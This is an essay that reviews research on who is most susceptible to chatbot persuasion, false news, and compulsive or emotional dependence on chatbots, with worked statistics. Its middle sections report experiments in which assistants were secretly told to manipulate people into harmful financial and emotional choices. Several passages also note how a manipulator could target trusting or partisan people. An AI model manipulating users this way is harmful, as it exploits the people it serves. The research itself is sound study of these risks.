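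The post gives a clearer example, the strategy of commitment, which relies on people's wish to act consistently with what they have already said or done. Its effects vary so much from person to person that Cialdini, Trost and Newsom developed a scale in 1995 to measure how much people prefer consistency. A salesman who makes a small request before a larger one should do better with people who score high on this scale.

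Broader scales, which try to measure susceptibility to persuasion in general, have had modest success with AI. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) compared scores on one such scale, StP-II, with how much an AI persuaded people in three experiments. People with higher scores were more persuadable in all three, but the link was statistically reliable only in the third experiment and in the pooled data. The researchers attribute the inconsistency to limited sample sizes, since the estimates were similar each time. Such a scale can describe a tendency across many people but still poorly predict whether a particular person will be persuaded.

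Evidence on personality and politics is also thin. Nai, Schemeil and Valli (2023) note that earlier studies focused almost entirely on what different kinds of people choose to watch and read, and rarely examined how they respond to it. Most of those studies also left out antisocial traits such as narcissism.

### Who changes their mind after talking to a chatbot

Chatbots persuade more strongly than adverts, so people's responses to them can vary more. In an experiment reported in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), a conversation with a chatbot raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by about 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a short campaign video. Someone who is immune to the chatbot is therefore further from the average response than someone who is immune to the video.

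*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) provides the largest body of evidence on voters. In its experiments, chatbots argued for rival candidates before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In the United States, a conversation with a pro-Harris chatbot raised the share of people intending to vote for Kamala Harris by 2.1 percentage points, and the effect was nearly the same among her supporters and Trump's.

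But the chatbot seems to have affected the two groups differently. Among Trump's supporters, it mostly changed candidate preferences and had close to zero effect on the stated likelihood of voting. Among Harris's supporters, it mostly raised that likelihood, by 2.4 points on a 100-point scale. Lin and colleagues suggest that persuasion among Trump's supporters and mobilization among Harris's produced similar changes in vote choice, so two groups can shift by similar amounts even when they respond quite differently.

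Some differences also came from the survey scale. At least half of the American participants on each side had already put their chance of voting at 100%, so they could not go higher. Among Harris's supporters who started below 100%, the stated likelihood of voting was 5.2 points higher after talking to the pro-Harris chatbot than after talking to the pro-Trump one. Among those who started at 100%, the difference was 0.5 points. Because the scale left the second group no room to rise, these figures do not show that committed voters are ten times harder to influence.

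A separate experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure produced the kind of imbalance that puzzled Sides. Strong opponents of legalizing psychedelic drugs moved about 15 points towards the measure after talking to a chatbot that supported it, while strong supporters moved about 6 points away after talking to one that opposed it. Because the two groups heard opposite arguments, the experiment can't show whether the opponents were easier to persuade or the arguments for legalization were better.

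#### Trust in AI

Lin and colleagues used causal forests to look for differences beyond party in Canada and Poland. A causal forest repeatedly divides participants by characteristics such as age or income to find groups in which the treatment had different effects. Of the 19 characteristics included in Canada, trust in AI was the most important, and the effects were larger among people who trusted AI more. In Poland, age was the most important, with smaller effects among older people.

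In these analyses, the researchers estimated the effects on participants whose data they hadn't used to build the forest, so the differences are less likely to be chance patterns in the data used to find them. However, the researchers decided on the analysis after the experiment. A characteristic's rank also depends on how often and how early the forest uses it to divide people, so a high rank doesn't mean that the characteristic explains much of the variation. The top-ranked characteristic also differed between the two countries.

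In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), the more people trusted a chatbot's competence, the more it persuaded them, and agreeable people trusted its competence more. Both links were weak. Multiplying them suggests that someone one standard deviation more agreeable than average would be about 0.03 standard deviations more persuaded through greater trust. People who knew more about AI trusted the chatbot's competence less, but they weren't significantly less persuaded.

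If trust in AI does make people easier for a chatbot to influence, the effect is mainly a level difference. A manipulator can use it to choose which people to send a chatbot to, and perhaps which people to approach through a human instead.

#### Personality and thinking style

The boldest claim about individual differences comes from Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*. In their study, Italian adults held four weekly conversations with an AI model about climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics, keeping the same topic and model throughout. After each conversation, they reported how much it had changed their views. *Talk2AI* (2026) describes the dataset, which covers 770 people. Those who reported larger changes tended to trust AI more and to score higher on agreeableness, extraversion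 and need for cognition.

Carrillo and colleagues used two kinds of statistical model to see how much of the variation in reported opinion change such characteristics explain. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, explained 34% of it. The forest was typically off by about 25 points on the 100-point scale, compared with about 31 for predicting the average for everyone. That is an improvement, but anyone using the forest to pick out susceptible people would still make many mistakes.

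In the other model, a linear mixed model, measured features of the people and their conversations explained 17% of the variation. Adding a separate baseline for each person raised this to 55%. The extra 38 percentage points reflect stable differences between people that the questionnaires didn't capture. These could be differences in susceptibility or in how people use a slider, since someone who habitually gives high answers would look persuadable every week.

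It is also unclear how well the random forest would work on people it wasn't trained on. Carrillo and colleagues tested it by cross-validation, training the model on four-fifths of the data, testing it on the remaining fifth, and repeating this until each fifth had been the test set. Each person had four conversations, so this tests the model on new people only if all four stay in the same fifth, and the method section doesn't specify that they did. Otherwise the forest could learn that a 43-year-old in a household of five tends to report large changes, and then be tested on the same person. The mixed model's personal baselines can't help predict results for new people, because estimating a baseline requires that person's own answers.

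Reported change is also an uncertain measure of real change. Participants stayed close to their initial convictions over the four weeks, even though many said the conversations had changed their views. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025), people found chatbots that shared their opinions highly persuasive, although those chatbots changed their opinions comparatively little. Agreeable people may simply be more willing to tell a researcher that a conversation influenced them. Carrillo and colleagues describe no control group that had a neutral conversation, so their study can't rule this out, and the "only" in its title overstates the evidence. In the models, reported change rises with certain traits, but this doesn't show that anyone is immune.

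The studies conflict on whether people with a high need for cognition are easier or harder to persuade. In Italy, they reported more change. In the experiments with the StP-II scale, people with a low need for cognition were easier to persuade, and this was the clearest result for any part of the scale. Differences in measurement could explain the conflict. So could a common theory of persuasion, in which people who enjoy thinking examine the arguments while others rely on cues such as a confident tone. People who enjoy thinking would then be easier than others to persuade with a well-reasoned message and harder to persuade with a slick one, which would make need for cognition a pattern difference. Neither study tests this explanation.

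#### Different decisions and different countries

The kind of decision can matter more than the traits researchers have measured. In the experiment by Sabour and colleagues described earlier, people with a manipulative assistant switched to a harmful option in about 60% of financial decisions and about 42% of emotional ones. People with the neutral assistant also made harmful switches more often in financial decisions (28.3% or 35.8%; the paper gives both figures) than in emotional ones, so part of the gap between the two kinds of decision is not due to manipulation.

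The neutral group also complicates the results on personality. The people with low self-esteem who made more harmful financial switches might have done so whoever advised them. They are more susceptible to manipulation only if it raises their rate of harmful switches by more than it raises other people's. Sabour and colleagues also excluded people whose physical or mental health might have made the study distressing. This was right, but it probably removed some of the people who would have differed most from the average.

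People switched about as often when the assistant had a list of psychological tactics as when it had only a hidden aim. With the list, the rates were 59.6% for financial decisions and 41.5% for emotional ones. This doesn't show that everyone responds to the same tactics, because the assistant chose which tactics to use and the experiment didn't compare different tactics on the same person.

Akbulut and colleagues provide the broadest comparison between settings, with nine studies testing Google's Gemini 3 Pro on public policy, finance and health. In some conversations they told the model to use particular manipulative techniques, and in others they gave it only a hidden goal. The results differed by subject and by country, so a test in one country may not predict the results in another. Lin and colleagues' results also differed by country. Rival chatbots left Canadians' candidate preferences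 about 10 points apart on a 100-point scale, and Americans' only about 3 points apart.

National differences of this kind are weak evidence that people in one country are easier to persuade than people in another. Voters may have had firmer opinions of Trump than of the Canadian candidates. Akbulut and colleagues adapted their tasks to each country and recruited through crowd-working platforms, whose users may represent one country's population better than another's.

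### How groups can be alike when individuals are not

The studies of adverts and the studies of individual susceptibility can both be right, because the variation in a message's effect has two parts:

total variance = variance between group averages + average variance within groups

Coppock's evidence concerns mainly the variance between groups. Kaptein and Eckles were interested in differences between individuals, most of which could lie within groups.

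Group averages can hide large differences between individuals, as the earlier example with two messages shows. Suppose half of each party responds more to message A and the other half responds more to message B. Each message then moves both Democrats and Republicans 6 points on average. The lines are parallel and party explains none of the variation, yet a manipulator who knew each person's type could gain 4 points by tailoring. The lines would also be parallel if each message moved every person 6 points, but then tailoring would gain nothing.

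Researchers could in principle detect the hidden variation by checking whether a message spreads opinions out, but the extra spread is tiny. Suppose ratings of a candidate have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and an advert's effect varies between people with a standard deviation of 0.3, six times the average effect that Coppock and colleagues found. If the effect is unrelated to people's earlier opinions, the standard deviation among viewers rises only to √(1.5² + 0.3²), or about 1.53. Researchers also could not tell from this test whether different messages work on different people.

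Measuring the same people repeatedly is more informative. Each participant in Sabour and colleagues' study faced three decisions. If everyone had the same 60% chance of making a harmful switch each time, about 22% of people would switch all three times and 6% would never switch. If instead 60% of people always switched and the rest never did, those figures would be 60% and 40%. Counting how many people switched zero, one, two or three times would therefore give some idea of how stable the differences between people are, although three decisions are too few to learn much about any one person.

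A study designed to measure how people differ in persuadability would give each person many messages on unrelated topics, using several kinds of appeal and repeating each kind. It would randomize the order and include occasions with no message, so that people who tend to give high answers would not be mistaken for persuadable people. It could then separate how persuadable a person is in general, which appeals work best on that person, and chance, which can't be told apart from the response to a single message.

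The number of messages would have to be large. Suppose people's general susceptibility has a standard deviation of 5 points, and a single comparison between a message and no message has an error of 15 points. The share of the variation in people's scores that reflects real differences after n comparisons is

25 / (25 + 225/n)

This is 10% with one comparison per person, 50% with nine and 80% with 36. Finding out which of two appeals works better on each person is harder, because both estimates contain errors. If the difference between their effects also has a standard deviation of 5 points, reaching 80% takes 72 comparisons for each appeal, or 144 in total.

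The researchers would also need to check their estimates on data they had not used to make them. To test whether a trait such as agreeableness predicts susceptibility, they would need new people. To test whether one person is especially susceptible to a certain kind of appeal, they would need to show the same person new messages. For example, if appeals to authority worked best on her in the first half of the study, they should still work best in the second.

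## Who believes and spreads false claims

Research on false news can draw on hundreds of thousands of individual judgements and on records of what people did online, which most persuasion experiments lack. It measures whether people see false claims, believe them or pass them on, and the people who do most of one don't always do most of another. Suppose a retired man sees twenty false stories a day, believes two and forwards them both, while a student sees two, believes both and forwards neither. The retired man does more to spread false news even though the student is easier to fool.

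### Who sees false news

Most people see little fake news. *Fake news on Twitter during the 2016 U.S. presidential election* (Grinberg, Joseph and colleagues, 2019) linked 16,442 Twitter accounts to American voter records and estimated what had appeared in each person's feed. The feeds of 1% of these people contained 80% of the appearances of links to fake news sources. Excluding the most extreme accounts, the average feed contained about 204 such links in the last month of the campaign, so someone who looked at 5% of their feed would have seen about ten.

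The researchers classified whole publishers rather than individual stories. They defined a fake news source as a site that looked like a news outlet but lacked editorial standards for accuracy. Their definition of fake news therefore included accurate reports on such sites and excluded misleading reports in mainstream newspapers.

Twitter has since become X and its users have changed, but newer browsing data show a similar pattern. *Exposure to (AI-Generated) Untrustworthy Websites in the 2024 U.S. Presidential Election* followed 1,069 American adults. A smaller share visited untrustworthy sites than in 2016 or 2020, but those who did went more often. The University of Utah's *Online exposure to medical misinformation concentrated among older adults* found that health misinformation also reaches a minority. Only 13% of participants visited a low-credibility health site in four weeks, and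 the top 10% made over three-quarters of the visits. The 10% figure adds little, because if 13% of people make all the visits, the top 10% must make at least 10/13 of them, or about 77%.

These figures also don't show whether the other 87% would resist a false health claim if they saw one. The Reuters Institute's *Are fears about online misinformation in the US election overblown?* quotes a review in *Nature* which found that the people who see the most false and inflammatory content have strong motives to seek it out. But a chatbot that answers a medical question wrongly can mislead people who would never have looked for such content.

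### Telling true from false

To study belief, researchers usually show people headlines and ask which are true. The number of correct answers mixes up discernment, which is the ability to tell true from false, with response bias, which is a general tendency to answer "true" or "false". Signal detection theory separates them. Let H be the share of true headlines that a person calls true, and F the share of false headlines that the same person calls true. Then

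discernment = z(H) − z(F)

response bias = [z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z turns a share into a position on a bell curve. It gives -0.84 for 20%, -0.25 for 40%, 0 for 50%, 0.25 for 60% and 0.84 for 80%.

Suppose a trusting reader believes 80% of true headlines and 40% of false ones, while a wary reader believes 60% and 20%. Both have a discernment of 1.09 and get 70% right on a test with equal numbers of true and false headlines. But their response biases are +0.29 and −0.29, and the trusting reader believes twice as many false headlines.

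Because most news is true, being wary can make a reader miss more true stories than false ones. If 50 of every 1,000 headlines are false, the wary reader believes 10 fewer false stories and 190 fewer true ones than the trusting reader.

Differences in wariness don't protect a population either. A population split evenly between these two kinds of reader believes 30% of the false headlines, while a uniform population halfway between them, with the same discernment and no bias, would believe 29%.

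### Which people, and which headlines

*Susceptibility to online misinformation* (Sultan, Tump and colleagues, 2024) pooled 256,337 judgements from 31 experiments on 11,561 Americans. Participants were right 68% of the time and had almost no overall bias towards answering "true" or "false". Their average discernment, or ability to tell true from false, was 1.19 on the scale of the statistical model, which adjusts for several characteristics at once.

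| Characteristic | Change in discernment | Change in tendency to answer "true" |
|---|---|---|
| Higher analytic thinking | +0.66 | −0.19 |
| Older age | +0.38 | −0.19 |
| Republican rather than Democrat | −0.42 | +0.12 |
| More education | No clear effect | +0.10 |
| Headline suits the reader's politics | No clear effect | +0.29 |
| Headline seems familiar | No clear effect | +1.03 |

The researchers measured analytic thinking with puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. They estimated the effect of familiarity separately because only six of the experiments measured it. The characteristics have different units, so the sizes of their effects are only roughly comparable.

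Older people did better than younger ones, although other research finds that they share more false news. One possible reason is that older people who join online studies are unusually comfortable with computers. How participants were recruited clearly matters, because those from one crowdsourcing site scored 0.60 higher than those from another, a gap half the size of the average discernment score. Sultan and colleagues suggest that the gap between the parties may arise partly because more of the false news in circulation favours conservative positions.

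The evidence on education is less settled. According to the University of British Columbia's summary of a 2025 24-country study by Kyrychenko and colleagues, less educated people were more vulnerable to misinformation. This may be compatible with the result from Sultan and colleagues, who compared people with similar analytic thinking. If education helps by improving how people think, their estimate for education would miss that benefit. The finding on age may not hold everywhere. *Susceptibility to misinformation about COVID-19 around the world* linked older age to lower susceptibility in Ireland, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States, but to higher susceptibility in Mexico.

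People differ in discernment, and this mostly affects how easily they are fooled overall, since a person with little of it is easier to fool with almost any headline. Political differences affect which falsehoods people believe, so the same one can convince one reader and fail with another. People more often answered "true" when a headline suited their side, whether or not it was true. The source matters in a similar way. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, reports that conservatives rated misinformation from conservative sources as more accurate than liberals did, and that the reverse held for liberal sources.

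A manipulator who only wants people to distrust elections can exploit such differences by telling Republicans that Democrats rigged the count and telling Democrats that Republicans did.

Analytic thinking may not help much against political bias. In the pooled data, analytic people were better at telling true headlines from false ones, but a headline's politics also swayed them slightly more. Sultan and colleagues advise caution about the second result because the effect is small. Some studies with large, representative samples also did not find it.

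Familiarity had the largest effect in the table, and a campaign can create it by repeating a claim. The six experiments asked people whether they had seen a headline before, so some participants may have found it familiar because they already believed it. However, other experiments controlled how often people saw a claim and also found that repetition increases belief, including among people with high cognitive ability. A campaign that can keep repeating a claim may therefore not need to identify gullible people.

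### What the Misinformation Susceptibility Test predicts

*The Misinformation Susceptibility Test (MIST)* (Maertens, Götz and colleagues, 2023) introduced a standard test for comparing individuals, in which people judge 20 headlines, half of them real, as true or false. The median score among 3,479 Americans was 14. About a fifth scored 10 or less, which is no better than guessing. A survey described on the University of Cambridge's page *The Misinformation Susceptibility Test* found that 36% of people aged 65 or over scored above 16, compared with 11% of those under 30.

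Scores are moderately stable. When people took the test again eight or nine months later, the correlation between their two scores was 0.58. If scores follow a bell curve, the higher scorer of any two people will score higher again about 70% of the time. Scores are therefore stable enough to describe groups, but someone who used them to choose individual victims would often choose wrongly.

It is less clear whether the test predicts behaviour. Scores correlated at 0.58 with a test of headlines about COVID-19 and 0.50 with a test of deceptive social media posts, but only 0.26 with a third set of items. All three test judgement, and Maertens and colleagues did not compare scores with records of what people read or shared. The gap between judgement and behaviour could be large, since *Digital literacy is associated with more discerning accuracy judgments* found that digital literacy predicted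 how well people judged headlines but did not reliably predict which ones they said they would share.

Despite its name, the test also doesn't measure susceptibility in the sense of how much a message changes someone. One of the false headlines the researchers tried out says the government is destroying evidence about the Kennedy assassination. Someone who has believed this for thirty years will call it true even though the headline hasn't changed their mind.

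Researchers can use the test to check whether training makes people more discerning or only more suspicious. Maertens and colleagues gave a short version to 421 people before and after they played *Bad News*, a browser game that teaches common misinformation techniques. After playing, they recognized more of the fake headlines but fewer of the real ones, and their overall discernment did not improve significantly (p = 0.07). The players started with better scores than most Americans, so the game might help others more.

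### High scorers and falsehoods from AI

The false headlines in the test came from GPT-2, an early text generator made by OpenAI, and the median American spotted 8 out of 10. That doesn't mean AI-written falsehoods are easy to spot, because the researchers generated thousands of headlines, had experts filter them, and kept those that best separated good judges from poor ones. They would have had no reason to keep a headline that fooled everyone, though a manipulator would. A high score therefore shows that a person is good at rejecting falsehoods that some people spot and others miss, but that person may be as easy to fool as anyone with other kinds.

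Conversations with chatbots lack some of the clues that help people judge headlines. Sultan and colleagues found that people were better at telling true headlines from false ones when they could see which outlet had published them. A chatbot may name no source for a claim, or may name a reputable one that never made it. It can also reply to doubts, so an analytic person who asks follow-up questions might catch it in a contradiction or might just give it more chances to persuade them. That risk is more serious because the most persuasive chatbots also tend to make more false claims.

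An experiment could separate these possibilities by giving people the test and then randomly assigning them to read a false claim, discuss it with a chatbot or discuss something neutral. If high scorers resisted the claim when they read it but changed their beliefs as much as low scorers when they discussed it, a defence that works against headlines would have failed against the chatbot.

### Who passes false news on

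On Twitter, sharing was even more concentrated than exposure. In the 2016 data from Grinberg and colleagues, 0.1% of people posted 80% of the links to fake news sources. But 0.1% of that sample is only about 16 accounts, too few to show what people who share this much are like.

Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg (2024), in *Supersharers of fake news on Twitter*, studied 664,391 registered voters during the 2020 election and found that 2,107 "supersharers", or 0.3%, posted 80% of the group's links to fake news. The supersharers were 58 years old on average, 59% were women and 64% were registered Republicans. At most about 7% appeared to be bots. Three-quarters of the average supersharer's posts were retweets, and the researchers think most of the volume came from people persistently retweeting manually.

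Fake news sharing is concentrated among supersharers more because they post so much than because they favor fake news. The average supersharer posted 2.8 links a day to fake news sources, roughly 280 times as many as the average voter in the study. Supersharers posted about 53 times as many political links of any kind (15.9 a day against 0.3), and the proportion of those links that came from fake news sources was about five times as high. These ratios are approximate because the published averages for ordinary voters are heavily rounded.

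Grinberg and colleagues' results also suggest that gullibility is not the main explanation. When people saw a link from a source that matched their politics, they were about as likely to share it whether or not the source was fake. We don't know whether supersharers believe what they post. Baribi-Bartov and colleagues could not tell whether the supersharers were campaigning, deliberately misleading people or spreading falsehoods by mistake.

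More recent studies have found similar concentration:

- On Bluesky, only 0.13% of users shared any link to a low-credibility source, according to *A longitudinal analysis of misinformation, polarization and toxicity on Bluesky* (2025). Ten accounts posted 62% of those links.
- *Predicting, Evaluating, and Explaining Top Misinformation Spreaders via Archetypal User Behavior* (2026) also attributes a disproportionate share of the spread to a small group, but finds that people who create content matter most. The supersharers of 2020 mostly passed on other people's posts.
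- On X before the 2024 election, about 3% of those who spread AI-generated text and 10% of those who spread AI-generated images accounted for 80% of each, as Chen, Ye and colleagues (2025) report in *Prevalence, Sharing Patterns, and Spreaders of Multimodal AI-Generated Content on X*.

The last result is the least relevant to falsehoods, since AI-generated posts can be true. The figure for text is also uncertain because the researchers' software classified only 1.4% of posts as AI-generated. If the software wrongly flagged 1% of human posts, people would have written most of that 1.4%.

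*Friends as Sensors* (2026), which uses data from 2024, finds that people in central positions in a network shared no more misinformation than people chosen at random, and that sharing differed along political lines. The supersharers of 2020 did have unusually influential positions, but they were so rare that a sample of well-connected people would include very few of them.

### Does unequal sharing protect anyone?

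Unequal sharing probably kept false news out of many people's feeds. Only 5.2% of registered voters on Twitter followed a supersharer. If the voters in the 2020 study had posted the same total number of links to fake news sources but had all shared equally, each would have posted about one every three months, and most people would probably have followed someone who did.

Fake news sources supplied 4.1% of the political news available to the average follower of a supersharer, compared with 1.7% for the average voter in the study. Repetition makes claims familiar, so showing a few people a false claim many times may produce more belief than showing it once to many people. Whether concentrating exposure among a few people reduces the total harm depends on how harm grows with exposure.

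Unequal sharing also lets a platform reduce fake news by limiting only the heaviest sharers. In a simulation by Grinberg and colleagues, a limit of 20 political links per person per day removed 32% of the content from fake news sources and affected only 1% of what people other than supersharers posted. No limit on heavy users could have done this if everyone had shared equally. But silencing every supersharer in the 2020 study would have removed only about a quarter of the fake news available to their average follower.

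Together the supersharers posted about 5,900 links a day to fake news sources, and one AI program could easily post as many. The supersharers' audience would be harder to replace. Baribi-Bartov and colleagues estimate roughly that the presidential candidates would have had to spend $20 million on digital adverts to reach as many people.

A person with a large enough audience can spread rumours widely without posting many. *Beyond the "Truth"* (2026) collected 11,000 of Donald Trump's posts on Truth Social from May to December 2024 and flagged only 29 as election rumours. By the paper's measure of influence, he still did more to spread such rumours than anyone else on the platform, with a score nearly twice that of the next user. In the week after he claimed that 20% of ballots in Pennsylvania were fraudulent, posts about that category of rumour rose by 35%, although other campaign news may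 have contributed to the increase.

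## Who develops compulsive use or emotional dependence

A slot machine can ruin someone who knows the odds, so researchers who study compulsive use look at loss of control, while those who study false news look at belief. Compulsive use is usually called "problematic use". Emotional dependence is a related problem in which someone comes to need a product, such as a chatbot, for comfort and feels distress without it.

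Researchers usually measure compulsive use and emotional dependence with questionnaires. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, had people answer several questions about each on five-point scales and averaged the answers. Such a scale has no natural point at which a problem begins, so anyone reporting how many people have a problem must choose a cut-off. Suppose scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.6. Then 20% of people count as problem users with a cut-off of 2.5, 5% with a cut-off of 3, and 0.6% with a cut-off of 3.5.

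Figures can be much higher when people label themselves. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which half of Americans called themselves addicted to their phones. It distinguishes common, mild overuse, which crowds out sleep, exercise or company, from the rare and severe dependence that gambling or drugs can cause.

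### Gambling and paid random rewards

A House of Lords committee reported in *Gambling Harm – Time for Action* (2020) that 60% of the British gambling industry's profits came from the 5% of gamblers who had a gambling problem or were at risk of one. On average, each of them brought in nearly 30 times as much profit as each of the remaining gamblers. Part of this concentration comes from how problem gamblers are defined, because the questionnaires that identify them ask whether people bet more than they can afford to lose.

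Video games sell a similar product called loot boxes, which are paid rewards with random contents. *Secondary analysis of loot box data* (Close, Spicer and colleagues, 2021) combined surveys of 7,767 buyers and found that about 5% of them accounted for about half of the spending. Spending rose with people's scores on a problem-gambling questionnaire but not with their income, so wealth doesn't seem to explain the heavy spending. The surveys can't show whether loot boxes cause gambling problems or attract people who already have them.

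Revenue of this kind gives designers a reason to find the heavy spenders. Imagine a game with 1,000 players, where 50 spend £100 a month and 950 spend £5. The designer tests a countdown offer that irritates most players. The 950 cut their spending by 5%, but the 50 increase theirs by 10%, so the game loses about £240 a month from the light spenders and gains £500 from the heavy ones. A test that counts only revenue will favour the offer, and the company can adopt it without knowing which players spent more or whether they could afford to.

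Recognizing heavy spenders early is worth even more. The average player in this game brings in just under £10 a month, and someone who will become a heavy spender is worth about ten times as much. The company can therefore afford to spend correspondingly more to recruit that person or keep them from quitting. A flat chatbot subscription weakens this incentive because heavy users pay the same as light users but cost more to serve. Advertising or a charge per message would restore it.

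### Social media and the average teenager

Research on social media has focused on well-being and found small average effects. People can respond very differently even when the average effect is small, as in the medical example from Gelman and colleagues, so researchers at the University of Amsterdam and Tilburg University tried to measure each teenager's response separately.

Beyens, Pouwels and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of social media on well-being differs from adolescent to adolescent*, asked 63 teenagers aged 14 and 15, six times a day for a week, how happy they felt and whether they had used social media in the past hour. On average, social media use made no clear difference to their happiness. But after passive use, such as looking at other people's posts, 46% felt better, 44% felt much the same and 10% (about six teenagers) felt worse.

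Vuorre, Johannes and Przybylski (2025), in *Three objections to a novel paradigm in social media effects research*, reanalysed the data and rejected these percentages for two reasons. The first is that each teenager supplied at most 42 reports, which makes any estimate of the effect on one person uncertain. After allowing for this uncertainty, they could confidently say that passive use made a noticeable difference for only one of the 63 teenagers. The results for the other 62 were inconclusive, so passive use may still have affected some of them.

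The second reason concerns the statistical model, which pulls each teenager's estimate towards the group average. This improves the guess about any one person, but it makes the group look more alike than it is. The individual estimates had a standard deviation of 0.27 points on the seven-point happiness scale, while the model's own estimate for the population was 0.42. The average effect was +0.17 points, and Vuorre and colleagues treated anything within 0.14 of zero as too small to notice. If effects follow a bell curve, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve lying below x, then

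share who feel worse = Φ((−0.14 − 0.17) / 0.42) ≈ 23%

share who feel better = 1 − Φ((0.14 − 0.17) / 0.42) ≈ 53%

The correction more than doubles the share who feel worse, though the margin of error runs from 8% to 39%. The cut-off also matters, since counting only changes of at least half a point would give 6% feeling worse and 22% feeling better.

Vuorre and colleagues only recorded what teenagers happened to do, so they don't conclude that social media harms a quarter of them. A teenager may open Instagram because they are already bored. Johannes, Masur and colleagues (2024), in *How should we investigate variation*, add that almost every psychological effect varies between people, so finding variation is unsurprising. They would rather researchers looked for characteristics that explain the variation, or studied individuals properly, one at a time.

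*Changing or stable?* (Pouwels, Beyens and colleagues, 2024), by several of the original researchers, tested whether the individual effects last. It followed 297 teenagers for three weeks in late 2019 and another three in June 2020. A teenager's general well-being was fairly stable between the periods (a correlation of 0.73), but the effect of social media on it was not (0.11). Only 3% showed a negative effect both times, and 51% changed category. A Covid lockdown fell between the periods, and noisy estimates would also have weakened the correlation. Even so, using the first results to predict which teenagers would be at risk in the second period would have worked little better than guessing.

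### Self-control on a smartphone

People's happiness after using social media is weak evidence of whether they can stop. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) studied self-control more directly, in an experiment with about 2,000 American smartphone users. The researchers paid some participants to use social media less for a few weeks. These participants kept using it less after the payments stopped, which suggests that use is partly habit. Some participants could also set limits on their own future screen time, and they cut their use substantially. This suggests a self-control problem, because people who already used their phones as much as they intended would not need the limits. Using an economic model based on these results, the researchers estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use.

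A few people probably could not account for all of that unwanted use. If only 5% of users had the problem, each would need to spend about six times as long on unwanted use as the average user spends on all use. With an average of two hours a day, that would be more than 12 hours a day. The hours in a day do not limit how much money a gambler can spend, which helps explain how 5% of gamblers can supply most of an industry's profits.

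The 31% estimate depends on the model, and people who volunteer for a study of their phone use may be more eager than others to cut down. The problem is also mild. Someone who spends 40 unwanted minutes a day on Instagram would have reason to want a limit, but few clinicians would call them an addict.

### Heavy users of chatbots

For chatbots, the best evidence on heavy users comes from two studies by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, both described by Phang and colleagues. In the first, software searched more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations for emotional signs, such as a user seeking support or expressing affection. The researchers looked closely at about 6,000 people who used ChatGPT's voice mode unusually heavily. Even in this group, most people rarely or never showed most of the signs. Only the top tenth showed them regularly, and a few people showed them in more than half of their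 conversations.

Heavy use and emotional use overlap, but they are different. In a survey of about 4,000 users, heavy users were only slightly more likely than a random sample of voice users to consider ChatGPT a friend, and only a minority of each group did.

The second study was a four-week trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They were randomly assigned to type or to speak with an engaging or reserved voice, and to receive personal topics, practical topics or none. Most participants used it for little more than the minimum time. At the end, the 10% who spent the most time using it reported more emotional dependence and more problematic use, and they socialized less with other people.

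The trial did not randomly assign how much people used the chatbot, however, which limits what it can show. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the full analysis. In the revised version, the randomly assigned conditions made no significant difference, but people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes. Heavy use may have made them lonelier, or lonely people may have used the chatbot more. The 981 people who completed the trial were also only 39% of those recruited, and those who dropped out may have responded differently.

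### Rare states in a very large population

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates what share of weekly ChatGPT users show signs of more serious trouble, but doesn't give the number of users. Phang and colleagues put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 400 million in early 2025, and the last column below applies the shares to that number.

| Possible sign in a given week | Share of users | Per million users | Among 400 million users |
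|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 700 | 280,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1,500 | 600,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1,500 | 600,000 |

ChatGPT had grown by October 2025, when OpenAI released the figures. The headline of TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025) implies at least 670 million weekly users. One person can show several signs, so adding the rows together would count some people more than once.

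The table doesn't show how many people ChatGPT has harmed. Many of the users it counts would have been suicidal or psychotic without ChatGPT, and some may have found its replies helpful. OpenAI also warns that detecting rare states produces false alarms. Suppose that 5 users in 10,000 are unhealthily attached, and that the software catches all of them but also wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 other users. It would report a rate of 0.15% instead of 0.05%, and about two-thirds of the users it flagged would not be unhealthily attached.

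Looser definitions give far higher figures. In a survey of 750 people in the UK published by the Bennett School (2025), nearly 1 in 20 said they relied on AI for emotional support, about 30 times OpenAI's figure for heightened attachment. OpenAI looked for attachment that comes at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations, but someone can rely on a chatbot for support without harming any of these.

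### Four weeks with a friendlier chatbot

The trial by Kirk and colleagues, mostly at the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, comes closer to showing cause and effect because they randomly varied how hard a chatbot tried to befriend people. For four weeks, 2,028 UK adults, chosen to match the census on age, gender and race, talked to a version of Meta's Llama model for five to ten minutes every weekday.

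The researchers changed the chatbot's manner with a steering vector, a pattern of numbers added to its internal calculations. Adding it made the chatbot relationship-seeking, so that it joked, claimed feelings and experiences, and confided in the user. Subtracting it made the chatbot cool and formal. Each participant used the chatbot with the vector set at one of five strengths, from −1 to +1, for the whole month. Half discussed personal and emotional matters with it, and half debated UK policy.

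In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people came to find the relationship-seeking versions less engaging and the relationship-avoiding ones more engaging. A developer who relied on first-session ratings would have overestimated the lasting advantage of the relationship-seeking versions almost threefold.

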